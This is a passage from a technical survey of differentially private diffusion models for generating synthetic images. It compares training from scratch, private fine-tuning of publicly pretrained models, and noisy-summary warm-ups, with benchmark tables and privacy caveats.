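A denoiser learns overall shapes when the noise is heavy, because only the coarse layout of a picture survives, and learns edges and texture when the noise is light. Dockhorn and colleagues compared four published recipes for choosing the noise levels and weighting the loss. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the FID ranged from 197 for the worst recipe to 97.8 for the best.

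That range overstates the effect of the noise levels, because the recipes also scale the network's inputs and outputs differently. The two best recipes, v-prediction and EDM, use nearly the same scaling and differ mainly in their noise levels. After accounting for the weights in the loss, noise levels above $s = 3$ make up about 12% of training under v-prediction and about 3% under EDM. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, v-prediction had an FID of 97.8, compared with 119 for EDM, and a classifier trained on its images reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for EDM. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the two were about equal, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ EDM had a slightly better FID.

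Dockhorn and colleagues argue that non-private training learns coarse structure easily, whereas strong privacy noise makes even that hard to learn, so it helps to train more on it. The evidence from Fashion-MNIST is weaker, because v-prediction gave better accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but a worse FID (115 against 93.5).

### How to generate from a badly trained denoiser

A random sampler, such as Ho and colleagues', adds back a little fresh noise at each step, while a deterministic sampler adds none. Both would produce the same distribution of images if the denoiser were perfect and the steps were very small. When the denoiser is poor, its errors accumulate in a deterministic run, but fresh noise can help later steps correct them.

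Random sampling gave better FIDs on MNIST at every privacy level. With the DDIM sampler, the random version scored 6.13 against the deterministic version's 10.9 at $\varepsilon = 10$, 34.2 against 50.4 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 97.8 against 120 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The comparison is not quite even, since the random version took 1,000 steps by default and the deterministic one took 50. Downstream accuracy barely differed between the two versions.

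A more adjustable random sampler, called Churn, did better still, but improving one measure of quality could worsen the other. On the same MNIST model at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, one setting gave an FID of 61.9 and an accuracy of 71.9%, while another gave an FID of 104 and an accuracy of 86.3%. The first setting probably produces cleaner-looking but less varied images, and a classifier needs the variety.

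Choosing a sampler by FID also adds to the privacy loss, because it means comparing the output with real images again. Dockhorn and colleagues tried 48 combinations in the first round of their search at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. They describe the privacy loss from tuning as small and, as most work in the field does, leave it out of the stated $\varepsilon$.

### Results on small images

DPDM beat every earlier method that used no public images, usually by a wide margin. The CelebA faces are only 32 pixels on a side. Dockhorn and colleagues trained the CelebA model without labels, so it has no accuracy figure.

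| Dataset | ε | DPDM FID | Best earlier FID | DPDM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 61.9 | 133 | 86.3% |
| MNIST | 1 | 23.4 | 56.2 | 95.3% |
| MNIST | 10 | 5.01 | 13.0 | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 78.4 | 160 | 72.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 37.8 | 109 | 79.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 18.6 | 56.8 | 86.2% |
| CelebA, 32×32 | 1 | 71.8 | none reported | n/a |
| CelebA, 32×32 | 10 | 21.1 | 189.5 | n/a |

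The FID and accuracy in each row come from the same model but from different sampler settings, so no single set of images achieved both. On their project page, Dockhorn and colleagues quote an FID of 5.01 and an accuracy of 98.1% together, but the images with an FID of 5.01 gave an accuracy of 97.3%, and those that gave 98.1% had an FID of 6.65. This matters a lot at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, though hardly at all at $\varepsilon = 10$.

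A hospital that only wants a classifier could skip the generator and train the classifier on its real scans with DP-SGD. Dockhorn and colleagues tested this alternative with three types of classifier. Convolutional networks were more accurate when trained on generated images at every privacy level on both datasets, for example 95.3% compared with 88.2% on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 1$. This is plausible because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter of the classifier, while training a classifier on generated images requires no added noise. Logistic regression, which has far fewer parameters, was more accurate when trained privately on real data in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.4 points.

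A hospital would use whichever classifier worked best, so the fairest comparison is between the best classifier trained on generated images and the best private classifier. The one trained on generated images does better at all three privacy levels on MNIST, but only at $\varepsilon = 10$ on Fashion-MNIST. The private classifiers used DPDM's batch size, clipping norm and number of passes, and might have done better with their own settings.

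On harder images, a classifier trained on the generator's output is much less accurate than one trained privately on the real images. In *DPImageBench*, Gong and colleagues retrained DPDM on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 10$, and a classifier trained on the generated images reached 36.8% accuracy. De and colleagues' private classifier, trained directly on the real images, reached 81.4% at $\varepsilon = 8$.

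### GANs again

Later comparisons only partly support the case for diffusion models. *From Easy to Hard++* lists FIDs for DPDM and for a GAN trained with DP-SGD, both under the same set-up. Camelyon is a large set of medical images in two classes.

| Dataset | GAN, ε = 1 | DPDM, ε = 1 | GAN, ε = 10 | DPDM, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 57.0 | 36.1 | 30.3 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 187.5 | 206.4 | 138.7 | 110.1 |
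| CelebA | 112.5 | 153.9 | 31.7 | 28.8 |
| Camelyon | 132.2 | 111.9 | 66.9 | 29.2 |

At $\varepsilon = 10$ the diffusion model does better than the GAN on all four datasets. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the GAN does better on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and its images also train better classifiers on MNIST, CelebA and Camelyon. One possible reason is that only the GAN's discriminator is trained on real images, so only the discriminator needs DP-SGD. The discriminator had 1.8 million parameters in this set-up, while the diffusion model had 3.8 million, and DP-SGD added noise to the gradients for all of them.

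*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) also found that privacy noise worsened FID less for GANs than for diffusion models. As the noise increased on MNIST, a GAN's FID rose from 50.0 to 94.9 and a standard diffusion model's from 66.9 to 182.8, although the diffusion model's images stayed useful for training classifiers until the noise was fairly high. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that private GANs are also more robust to membership inference. Diffusion models look like the better choice when the privacy guarantee is loose, but this is much less clear at $\varepsilon = 1$.

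### Where DPDM stops working

Dockhorn and colleagues report their attempts at harder datasets in an appendix. The CIFAR-10 model with an FID of 97.7 was trained for 500 passes through the data with the full 32 noisy copies per image, so a lack of compute is probably not the main problem. ImageNet's size limited them to 100 passes and eight copies, but they still got a better FID there.

*DPImageBench* also reports precision and recall, which help to show what goes wrong on CIFAR-10. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to some real image, judged by Inception's features. Recall is the share of real images that have a generated image close by. For DPDM at $\varepsilon = 10$, precision was 0.63 on MNIST and 0.59 on CIFAR-10, but recall fell from 0.73 on MNIST to 0.04 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model therefore covers a tiny part of the variety in its training set. Precision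 can also be fairly high when image quality is poor, since Dockhorn and colleagues could see no clear objects in their own CIFAR-10 samples.

Image quality was also worse at higher resolution. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the CelebA FID was 78.3 for images 64 pixels on a side, compared with 21.1 at 32 pixels. The 64-pixel faces were recognisable as faces but distorted. Resolution may not be the only cause, because the 64-pixel model used eight noisy copies per image and its network had only 11% more parameters. Dockhorn and colleagues expect the problem to persist if the number of images stays fixed, because higher-resolution images need larger networks, which receive more privacy noise.

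DPDM's results at strict privacy levels are also somewhat sensitive to the set-up. The common set-up used for the GAN comparison roughly reproduces DPDM's FIDs on MNIST and CelebA at $\varepsilon = 10$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ its FIDs are worse, at 36.1 instead of 23.4 on MNIST and 153.9 instead of 71.8 on CelebA. This may be partly because its network was about twice the size of the original.

### Giving DP-SGD less to learn

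The main change since 2025 has been to stop using DP-SGD for things a model can learn more easily by other means. In *From Easy to Hard*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) attribute DPDM's poor results on complex images to the slow progress of DP-SGD, and add a warm-up before it. They take a random group of private images, scale down the pixel values of any image whose norm exceeds a limit, average the images and add privacy noise. They repeat this to make a small set of blurry "central images", train the diffusion model on those in the ordinary way, and then switch to DP-SGD with the rest of the privacy budget.

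The averages can be accurate with little privacy loss because they are short lists of numbers. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, while the network has 3.8 million parameters. For the same noise multiplier and group size, the noise on the average picture is about 70 times smaller, relative to the clipping norm, than the noise on the average gradient. If the images have labels, the developer can also average each class separately without additional privacy loss, since each image belongs to one class.

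At $\varepsilon = 1$, the warm-up cut the FID from 36.1 to 13.7 on MNIST and from 206.4 to 139.8 on CIFAR-10. The benefit on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 10$ is uncertain. *From Easy to Hard++* reports that the FID improved from 110.1 to 95.3, but *DPImageBench* reports that it worsened slightly, to 114.0. Both papers report that downstream accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.3%.

Averaging works best when the images look alike. An average of many handwritten sevens is still a seven, but an average of many photographs of dogs is a brown smudge. *From Easy to Hard++* therefore adds a middle stage, which captures more texture and edges:

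1. Turn each private image into a list of sines and cosines of random combinations of its pixels. Every such list has length exactly 1.
2. Average the lists over all $N$ images and add privacy noise. Adding or removing one image moves the average by at most $1/N$, so little noise is needed.
3. Train a small one-pass generator to produce images whose average list matches the noisy one.
4. Train the diffusion model on the generator's images, after the central images and before DP-SGD.

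This lowered the CIFAR-10 FID to 120.4 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 69.0 at $\varepsilon = 10$, with a downstream accuracy of 47.0% at $\varepsilon = 10$. On Camelyon at $\varepsilon = 1$, the FID fell from DPDM's 111.9 to 31.0 and accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.0%. A classifier trained on the real Camelyon images without privacy reaches 87.7% in *DPImageBench*, so there is little left to gain on that task. The equivalent figure for CIFAR-10 is 93.1%, so the synthetic images for that dataset are still far from usable.

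Che, Xu and Wu (2026), in *StraightDP*, apply the same idea to the diffusion noise levels. They use rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion that moves from noise to image along a straight line. When the input is almost pure noise, it contains hardly any information about the picture, so the best guess is the average image of the requested class. They release noisy class averages once, use them for the noisy end of the path, and use DP-SGD only for the rest. Dockhorn and colleagues had responded to the same difficulty by training more on high noise levels.

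*StraightDP* does not train from scratch, since its models are first trained on public images of Japanese characters, but its tests are informative about DPDM. At $\varepsilon = 1$ on MNIST, using the whole privacy budget for DP-SGD gave 21% downstream accuracy, even with noise multiplicity. Adding the class averages raised it to 72%. DPDM had reached 95% at the same $\varepsilon$ with no public images. Che and colleagues attribute such gaps to batches that are orders of magnitude larger and to different training schedules, so noise multiplicity evidently cannot make up for small batches.

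Another approach is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) treats a blurred version of each private image as public. It trains a diffusion model on the blurred images without privacy noise, then uses DP-SGD to learn the detail. The guarantee covers only what the blur hides, so the method does not satisfy ordinary differential privacy. It could suit street scenes where only faces and number plates are sensitive, but not hospital scans if the blurred versions still showed the patient's condition.

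*How to DP-fy Your Data* describes training from scratch as the field's initial approach. Most later methods start from a model pretrained on public images, but training from scratch remains the fallback when no public images resemble the private ones.

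## Pretraining on public images and fine-tuning privately

A diffusion model trained only on private images has to learn everything through noisy gradients, even what edges, shadows and textures look like, which isn't private information. A developer can instead teach the model those things first with ordinary training on public images (public pretraining), then use DP-SGD only for what is particular to the private set (private fine-tuning). The public stage adds nothing to $\varepsilon$ because the guarantee compares a run that includes Anna's scan with a run that doesn't, and both runs start from the same public weights.

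### Why a head start helps

The main benefit of pretraining on public images is that the noisy part of training can be much shorter. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues pretrained a diffusion model with 80 million parameters for 200,000 steps on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 pixels on a side. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for only 200 noisy steps, whereas their MNIST model, trained from scratch, needed 4,000.

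With the same data, batch size and $\varepsilon$, a run of 200 steps adds about a twentieth as much noise to the weights as a run of 4,000. A model trained from scratch can't take advantage of this, because its weights have to move a long way and a shorter run reduces how far they can move by the same factor. A pretrained model starts close to a good set of weights, so a short run may be enough.

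Short runs also make large networks practical. Increasing the parameter count from 4.2 million in the MNIST model to 80 million in the CIFAR-10 model would, on its own, make the noise vector about 4.4 times longer. But the CIFAR-10 batches were four times larger and the run was 20 times shorter, so by a rough estimate the noise at each step stayed under twice the clipping norm $C$, compared with 1.43 times $C$ for MNIST.

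What a denoiser learns carries over to new images better at some noise levels than at others. Removing a little noise is much the same task for any natural picture. When the input is nearly pure noise, almost any change towards a natural-looking picture is an improvement. At the levels in between, the denoiser determines what the picture shows, and the right result depends on the dataset. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore concentrated private training on the middle noise levels. They drew 78.5% of their random samples from steps 30 to 600 of the 1,000, compared with 57% under uniform sampling. This lowered the CIFAR-10 FID from 11.6 to 9.8.

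Dockhorn and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more training on heavy noise was useful at strict privacy levels. The two results are compatible because a model trained from scratch still has to learn coarse layout, which a pretrained model has already learned. Membership inference also works best at middle noise levels, which suggests that the model stores most of its dataset-specific information there.

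### The 2023 results

The February 2023 paper by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues was the turning point for harder images. Besides pretraining, they scaled up two existing methods, large batches and averaging the loss over copies of each image. Their software could handle batches of up to 32,768 images, and the reported CIFAR-10 model used 16,384, about a third of the dataset, at every step. They averaged each image's loss over 128 copies before clipping, each with its own noise level and some of them mirrored. Dockhorn and colleagues had seen the gains level off at about 32 copies, but Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that the FID kept falling up to 256. They stopped at 128 to limit computation.

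At $\varepsilon = 10$ the model reached an FID of 9.8 on CIFAR-10. The best earlier result was 26.8, from a method that also relied on ImageNet, and training from scratch had given 97.7. Even at $\varepsilon = 1$ the new model beat the earlier record for $\varepsilon = 10$.

A classifier trained on 50,000 of the generated images was right 72.9% of the time, up from 51.0% for the earlier method. Generating more images does not weaken the privacy guarantee, so the researchers made a million, and accuracy rose to 86.0%. Combining five classifiers increased it further, to 88.0%. On MNIST, extra images made almost no difference, presumably because 50,000 digits already cover most of the variety.

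To check whether the model was simply producing ImageNet pictures, the researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from CIFAR-10 images, which it did with 98.0% accuracy. It labelled 92% of the generated images as CIFAR-10, so 200 noisy steps moved the output a long way towards the private data.

For someone who needs only one classifier, training it privately on real images is still better than training it on generated ones. De and colleagues' private classifier, also pretrained on public images, reached 96.6% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$. A generator is more useful to someone who wants to try many models, since each private training run on the real data adds to the privacy loss. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compared three classifier designs under a range of settings, and the option that performed best on generated images was the best or second-best on real images. The ranking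 was less reliable among variants of the same design, and they recommend using synthetic data only to choose a general direction.

They also fine-tuned the ImageNet model on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue, at $\varepsilon = 10$. The training images came from three hospitals and the test images from another. A classifier trained on the generated images detected tumours with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for their best private classifier trained on the real images. The best non-private result at the time was 96.5%.

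The classifier had also been pretrained on ImageNet32, which weakens this result as evidence that pretraining the diffusion model on everyday photographs helps with medical images. On CIFAR-10, pretraining the classifier raised accuracy from 72.9% to 86.6% with the same number of generated images. In *DP-LDMs*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2023) reached only 85.4% on Camelyon17 using a classifier without this pretraining, and they suggest this as a reason for the gap.

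### Training only part of the network

If the public model has already learned most of what the task requires, perhaps DP-SGD should update only a small part of it. The privacy accounting doesn't depend on how many parameters are trained, so a developer who freezes part of the network can keep the same noise multiplier and the same $\varepsilon$ while adding noise to fewer gradient coordinates.

Liu and colleagues' method, DP-LDM, pretrains both parts of a latent diffusion model on public images, the network that compresses pictures and the diffusion model that works on the compressed versions. The private stage then updates only the attention layers and the part that encodes the class label. The reasoning is that the other layers hold general visual features, while attention determines which features matter in a given context, and a new dataset mainly changes which features matter. An experiment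 on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 10$ is consistent with this. Fine-tuning attention layers gave an FID of 8.4, while fine-tuning the residual blocks, which hold many of the features, gave 105.5.

DP-LDM was also the first such method to produce images of 256 by 256 pixels. On CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, it reached an FID of 19.0 at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 25.6 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Fine-tuning for CIFAR-10 took 15 GPU hours, after 192 hours of pretraining that could be reused for two other datasets. Liu and colleagues cite 1,250 GPU hours for the method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues.

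A later method goes further by restricting the form of each update. Tsai, Li and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Take a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $h$ columns. LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

Here $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times h$, with a small rank $r$. For a 512 by 512 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training 16,384 numbers instead of 262,144. The method, DP-LoRA, applies these updates to the attention layers and the output layers that follow them, and averages each image's loss over four noise levels. On CIFAR-10 it trains 433,000 of 105 million parameters, which makes the privacy noise vector about 16 times shorter than if the whole network were trained.

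The reported results favour DP-LoRA throughout:

| Test | Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 64×64, FID | DP-LDM | 21.1 | 16.1 | 14.3 |
| CelebA, 64×64, FID | DP-LoRA | 12.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| CelebA-HQ, 256×256, FID | DP-LDM | 25.6 | 20.5 | 19.0 |
| CelebA-HQ, 256×256, FID | DP-LoRA | 20.0 | 18.2 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | DP-LDM | 51.3% | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | DP-LoRA | 67.8% | 73.0% | 74.0% |

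However, much of the improvement seems to come from a better public model. On 64-pixel CelebA at $\varepsilon = 1$, DP-LoRA had an FID of 21.4, no better than DP-LDM, when the public model had trained for five passes through ImageNet. With 15 passes and the same private settings, the FID fell to 16.8. This was about half of the total drop to 12.0. The rest came from further pretraining, a higher rank and the output layers.

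Liu and colleagues had also tried LoRA and found it slightly worse than training the attention layers in full. On 64-pixel CelebA at $\varepsilon = 10$, the best LoRA rank gave an FID of 16.0, compared with 14.3 for full training. They think their large batches had already reduced the noise enough for full updates to work better. On CIFAR-10, the choice of layers mattered far more than the use of LoRA. LoRA in all the attention layers gave an FID of 26.8 and full updates to all of them gave 25.8, while training only the later attention layers gave 8.4.

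The two papers also disagree about what share of its parameters DP-LDM trains. Liu and colleagues say about 10%. Tsai and colleagues count 90 million out of 105 million for CIFAR-10, and between 60% and 84% for CelebA. If the higher count is right, training few parameters explains little of DP-LDM's success.

### Choosing which layers to train

Picking layers by hand has two drawbacks. It takes many trial runs, and every trial on the private images reveals a little more about them. It also matters a lot with a model as large as Stable Diffusion, where LoRA in every attention layer ruined the output and leaving out the middle layers rescued it. *DP-SAPF*, from May 2026, automates the choice. Gong and colleagues proceed as follows:

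1. For each private image, compute the gradient for all the attention matrices together and clip it to a fixed length.
2. Average the clipped gradients over the whole dataset and add privacy noise, once.
3. Rank the matrices by the length of their noisy average gradient, and keep the top 20% to 50%.
4. Train LoRA updates for those matrices with DP-SGD and freeze everything else.

A large gradient is easier to distinguish from the privacy noise, and a matrix with a small gradient probably needs little adjustment. The selection step uses 0.17% of the privacy budget at $\varepsilon = 10$ and about 13% at $\varepsilon = 1$ in the CelebA runs.

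Selecting the matrices instead of choosing them at random raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the output from 16.2% to 74.6% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 10$. The results barely changed when between 20% and 50% of the matrices were selected, but on CelebA the model deteriorated sharply at 70%. Without privacy noise, training only the selected matrices gives 76.9% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for LoRA in all the attention layers. The developer accepts this lower potential accuracy to keep the run from collapsing.

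Gong and colleagues also measured how useful Stable Diffusion's images were before any fine-tuning, which few papers in this area do. The table gives downstream accuracy. OCTMNIST is a set of retinal scans in four classes, so guessing would score about 25%. The CelebA task is to tell male from female faces.

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | No privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 73.1% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
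| CelebA, 256×256 | 89.6% | 84.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| Camelyon | 61.1% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 81.2% |
| OCTMNIST | 25.0% | 44.6% | 46.2% | 50.3% |

On CelebA, fine-tuning on the private images raised classifier accuracy by 0.6 points, to 90.2%, at $\varepsilon = 10$ and lowered it at $\varepsilon = 1$. The 90.2% alone would therefore overstate the benefit of private training, because the public model could nearly reach it already. Fine-tuning did make the generated faces look much more like the real dataset, with the FID falling from 110.0 to 23.6 at $\varepsilon = 10$.

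In the medical rows, by contrast, fine-tuning helped a lot, and removing the privacy noise would help only a little more. The retinal images are poor mainly because Stable Diffusion is a bad starting point for them. A version of Stable Diffusion adapted to medical images produced the best retinal images of four public models before fine-tuning, with an FID of 128.1, but after fine-tuning its FID of 99.1 was the worst of the four. How to choose a public model remains an open question.

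### Scanned documents

*DP-DocLDM* (August 2025) applies the approach to office documents such as letters, forms and invoices. It fine-tunes about 32 million parameters, everything except the part that encodes the noise level, so it isn't a method for training fewer parameters. It adds more help from outside the private images. Text-recognition software finds the lines of text on each page and turns them into a black-and-white mask, and the diffusion model learns to fill in a page with that layout. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate model for each type of document, because documents of the same type can look very different.

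Both changes helped on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes. With plain pretraining and one model for all classes, a classifier trained on the generated pages reached 57.2% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10$. Using a separate model for each class raised this to 73.0%, and adding layouts and class labels raised it to 77.7%. When the researchers instead pretrained on randomly cropped pages, so that the public images resembled the private ones less, accuracy with separate models dropped from 73.0% to 68.3%.

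The gains over a classifier trained privately on the real pages depended on the size of the dataset. These are the best accuracies for each approach:

| Dataset | Approach | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP, 320,000 training pages | Generated pages | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| RVL-CDIP, 320,000 training pages | Private classifier | n/a | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Tobacco3482, 2,504 training pages | Generated pages | 72.6% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
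| Tobacco3482, 2,504 training pages | Private classifier | n/a | 71.6% | 74.3% |

A gain of eight points on a set of 2,504 pages is what a small organisation would hope for, but the stated guarantee doesn't cover the generated pages. The researchers generated them from layouts taken from the private training pages, without adding privacy noise to the layouts. This uses the private data a second time, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the generated pages through post-processing. An outsider could learn from a synthetic page exactly where the lines of text fell on a real one. The paper also sets $\delta$ to exactly $1/n$, which is too large to be safe.

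The pretraining data may also overlap with the private data. The public set was IIT-CDIP, a collection of 11 million scanned pages, and the private set, RVL-CDIP, is a sample from that collection. The paper describes filtering the public pages by class but doesn't mention removing the ones that also appear in the private set. If they weren't removed, the model was pretrained on those pages without any privacy protection.

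### Is public data free to use?

Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to this approach more generally in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022). They argue that an image on the public web can still be sensitive, because someone may have posted it without the subject's consent or for a small audience. They also argue that the usual benchmarks overstate how well the method works, because their public images are much closer to the private ones than they would be in a sensitive application.

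A guarantee from private fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning images. Carlini and colleagues recovered photographs of recognisable people from Stable Diffusion, and fine-tuning such a model with $\varepsilon = 1$ does nothing to protect those people. If a hospital fine-tunes on patient scans, the patients are probably still safe, since a pretraining set of everyday photographs is unlikely to include their scans. But the people in the pretraining set remain at risk, and calling the finished model "differentially private" without saying whose images the guarantee covers would mislead them.

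Liu and colleagues accept that public data may contain sensitive information, but argue that pretraining on it is still the most promising way to get useful results from models of this size. They hope for better-curated public datasets. This fairly describes the state of the field, but it doesn't answer the objection. Their own text-to-image model was pretrained on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned images from the web.

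In *DPImageBench*, Gong and colleagues are stricter about pretraining data. They exclude LAION because of privacy and copyright concerns, and use ImageNet and Places365, a collection of photographs of places. Excluding LAION seems a sensible minimum, although ImageNet's pictures also came from the web and some show identifiable people.

Overlap between the two sets is worse, because it can undo the protection of the private images. If Anna's scan were also in the pretraining set, the starting weights would depend on it without any added noise. *DP-SAPF* acknowledges that the training data of its public models may partly overlap with its private datasets. Gong and colleagues therefore test four public models and compare methods only when they use the same one. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show that the guarantee holds for images the public model was already trained on. Pretraining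 from scratch on a known dataset would avoid the problem, but they consider it too slow and expensive.

### When pretraining helps

The objection about benchmarks can be tested. *DPImageBench* compared DPDM, which uses no public images, with a version of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' method that pretrains a similar diffusion model on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, and EuroSAT contains satellite images of land.

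| Dataset | No pretraining, ε = 1 | Pretrained, ε = 1 | No pretraining, ε = 10 | Pretrained, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.9% | 59.3% | 36.8% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 17.3% |
| CelebA | 74.5% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Camelyon | 80.6% | 85.2% | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| MNIST | 89.2% | 94.5% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.4% | 79.2% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| EuroSAT | 48.8% | 46.6% | 72.8% | 73.8% |

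Pretraining helped most on CIFAR-10, whose aeroplanes, dogs and lorries all have close counterparts in ImageNet. It made almost no difference on satellite images, and made the results slightly worse at $\varepsilon = 1$. Gong and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps when the public images resemble the private ones but doesn't always help otherwise. So Tramèr and colleagues were right that success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a method will work on unusual data.

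Results can be poor even when the private images resemble the public ones. CIFAR-100 is about as close to ImageNet as CIFAR-10 is, but its results are still poor, probably because each class has only 450 training images to outweigh the noise. The privacy level at which pretraining helped most varied by dataset. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, it helped mainly at $\varepsilon = 1$, probably because DPDM already does well on them at $\varepsilon = 10$. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are harder, the gain was larger at $\varepsilon = 10$.

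A mismatched public dataset can apparently hurt results badly when the method freezes most of the network. Liu and colleagues reported 95.9% on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 1$ after pretraining DP-LDM on handwritten letters. In *DPImageBench*, which didn't use the letters, the same method reached 44.2%, about half of what DPDM reached when trained from scratch. Tsai and colleagues point out that the benchmark also used different network designs and settings, so the pretraining data may not explain the whole gap.

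The size and variety of the public set also matter. When Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned on 32-pixel CelebA at $\varepsilon = 10$, the FID was 7.7 after pretraining on ImageNet and 39.3 after pretraining on CIFAR-10. A gender classifier's accuracy hardly changed, at 93.9% with ImageNet and 93.3% with CIFAR-10. The choice of public set therefore matters much more to a developer who needs realistic faces than to one who needs only a simple classifier.

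PrivImage improves the match by choosing public images similar in content to the private ones. It trains a classifier on the public labels, uses it to count the kinds of content in the private set, and adds privacy noise to the counts. It then pretrains only on public images of the most common kinds. In *DPImageBench* this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ from 59.3% to 74.5%. On EuroSAT, accuracy rose by less than a point at $\varepsilon = 1$ and fell by nearly three at $\varepsilon = 10$. Selection can't do much if the public collection has no suitable images. Gong and colleagues also found that pretraining works better with class labels than without them.

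Camelyon is the closest of these datasets to what a hospital might hold, and public images help only modestly there. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ from 80.6% to 85.2%. The staged warm-up in *From Easy to Hard++* reached 84.0% on the same task without any public images. A hospital that can't find a public dataset it trusts may therefore lose very little accuracy by using the staged warm-up instead.

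## Adding privacy noise to image summaries instead of every gradient

DP-SGD releases thousands of noisy gradients, each with one number for every trained parameter. A developer can instead compute a short summary of the private images, add noise to it once, and train on the noisy summary for as long as they like. This training doesn't increase $\varepsilon$ because of the post-processing rule.

The total noise is smaller than in DP-SGD because a summary has hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of the millions in a gradient. Releasing one summary also requires a smaller noise multiplier than releasing a long series of gradients. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, one release needs a multiplier of about 3.7, while Dockhorn and colleagues' MNIST run needed 18.28, even though each step used only a fraction of the images. However, the model can learn only what the summary contains.

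### A head start from noisy averages

DP-FETA, the method in *From Easy to Hard*, uses blurry averages only to warm up the model, then trains it with DP-SGD. Li and colleagues made 50 averages for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 500 for CelebA and Camelyon. A diffusion model soon memorises 50 images, which doesn't harm privacy but makes the model a poor starting point for DP-SGD. So they altered each average with a random sequence of operations, chosen from 14 kinds, every time the model trained on it. This lowered the final FID by an average of 12.4%.

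Every extra average uses up some of the privacy budget, so the noise in the DP-SGD stage has to rise. Li and colleagues measured the trade-off at $\varepsilon = 1$:

| Averages | Fashion-MNIST noise multiplier | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | CelebA noise multiplier | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 77.7% | 5.9 | 81.9% |
| 50 | 13.2 | 82.1% | 6.0 | 84.0% |
| 500 | 16.1 | 80.7% | 6.8 | 86.5% |
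| 1,000 | 24.4 | 78.5% | 8.1 | 81.4% |
| 1,250 | 40.0 | 77.4% | 9.2 | 81.2% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the first 50 averages used almost none of the privacy budget and gave most of the benefit. With 1,250 averages, the warm-up did more harm than good on both Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. CelebA has about three times as many images, so each average uses less of the budget there, and faces vary enough for the extra averages to be useful. With the warm-up, models needed 18% as many DP-SGD steps to reach the same FID.

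Li and colleagues also tried the most common value of each pixel in place of the average. They counted how often each value occurs at each position and added noise to the counts. One image changes a count at every position, so a 784-pixel image needs noise $\sqrt{784} = 28$ times as large as a single pixel would. The results were slightly worse than with the average on most datasets, and the summaries of colour photographs were visibly noisier.

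### How FETA-Pro divides the budget

FETA-Pro, the method in *From Easy to Hard++* (January 2026), adds the middle stage, in which a small generator learns to match noisy averages of sines and cosines. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 1$, the best split of the privacy budget was 0.3% for the average pictures, 2.9% for the sines and cosines, and 96.8% for DP-SGD. These percentages are shares of the privacy accountant's running total, which adds up across the stages.

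Using too much of the privacy budget on the early stages lowers accuracy. When 81% of the budget went to the average pictures, the DP-SGD noise multiplier rose from 15.4 to 152, and accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Across the 25 splits tested, accuracy varied by 6.6 points on MNIST and 9.7 on Fashion-MNIST. As usual, the stated $\varepsilon$ doesn't include the privacy loss from this search.

The researchers also removed each stage in turn. These are the FIDs at $\varepsilon = 1$, with CelebA and Camelyon at 32 by 32 pixels:

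| Dataset | DP-SGD only | With average pictures | With sines and cosines | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36.1 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| CelebA | 153.9 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 48.0 |
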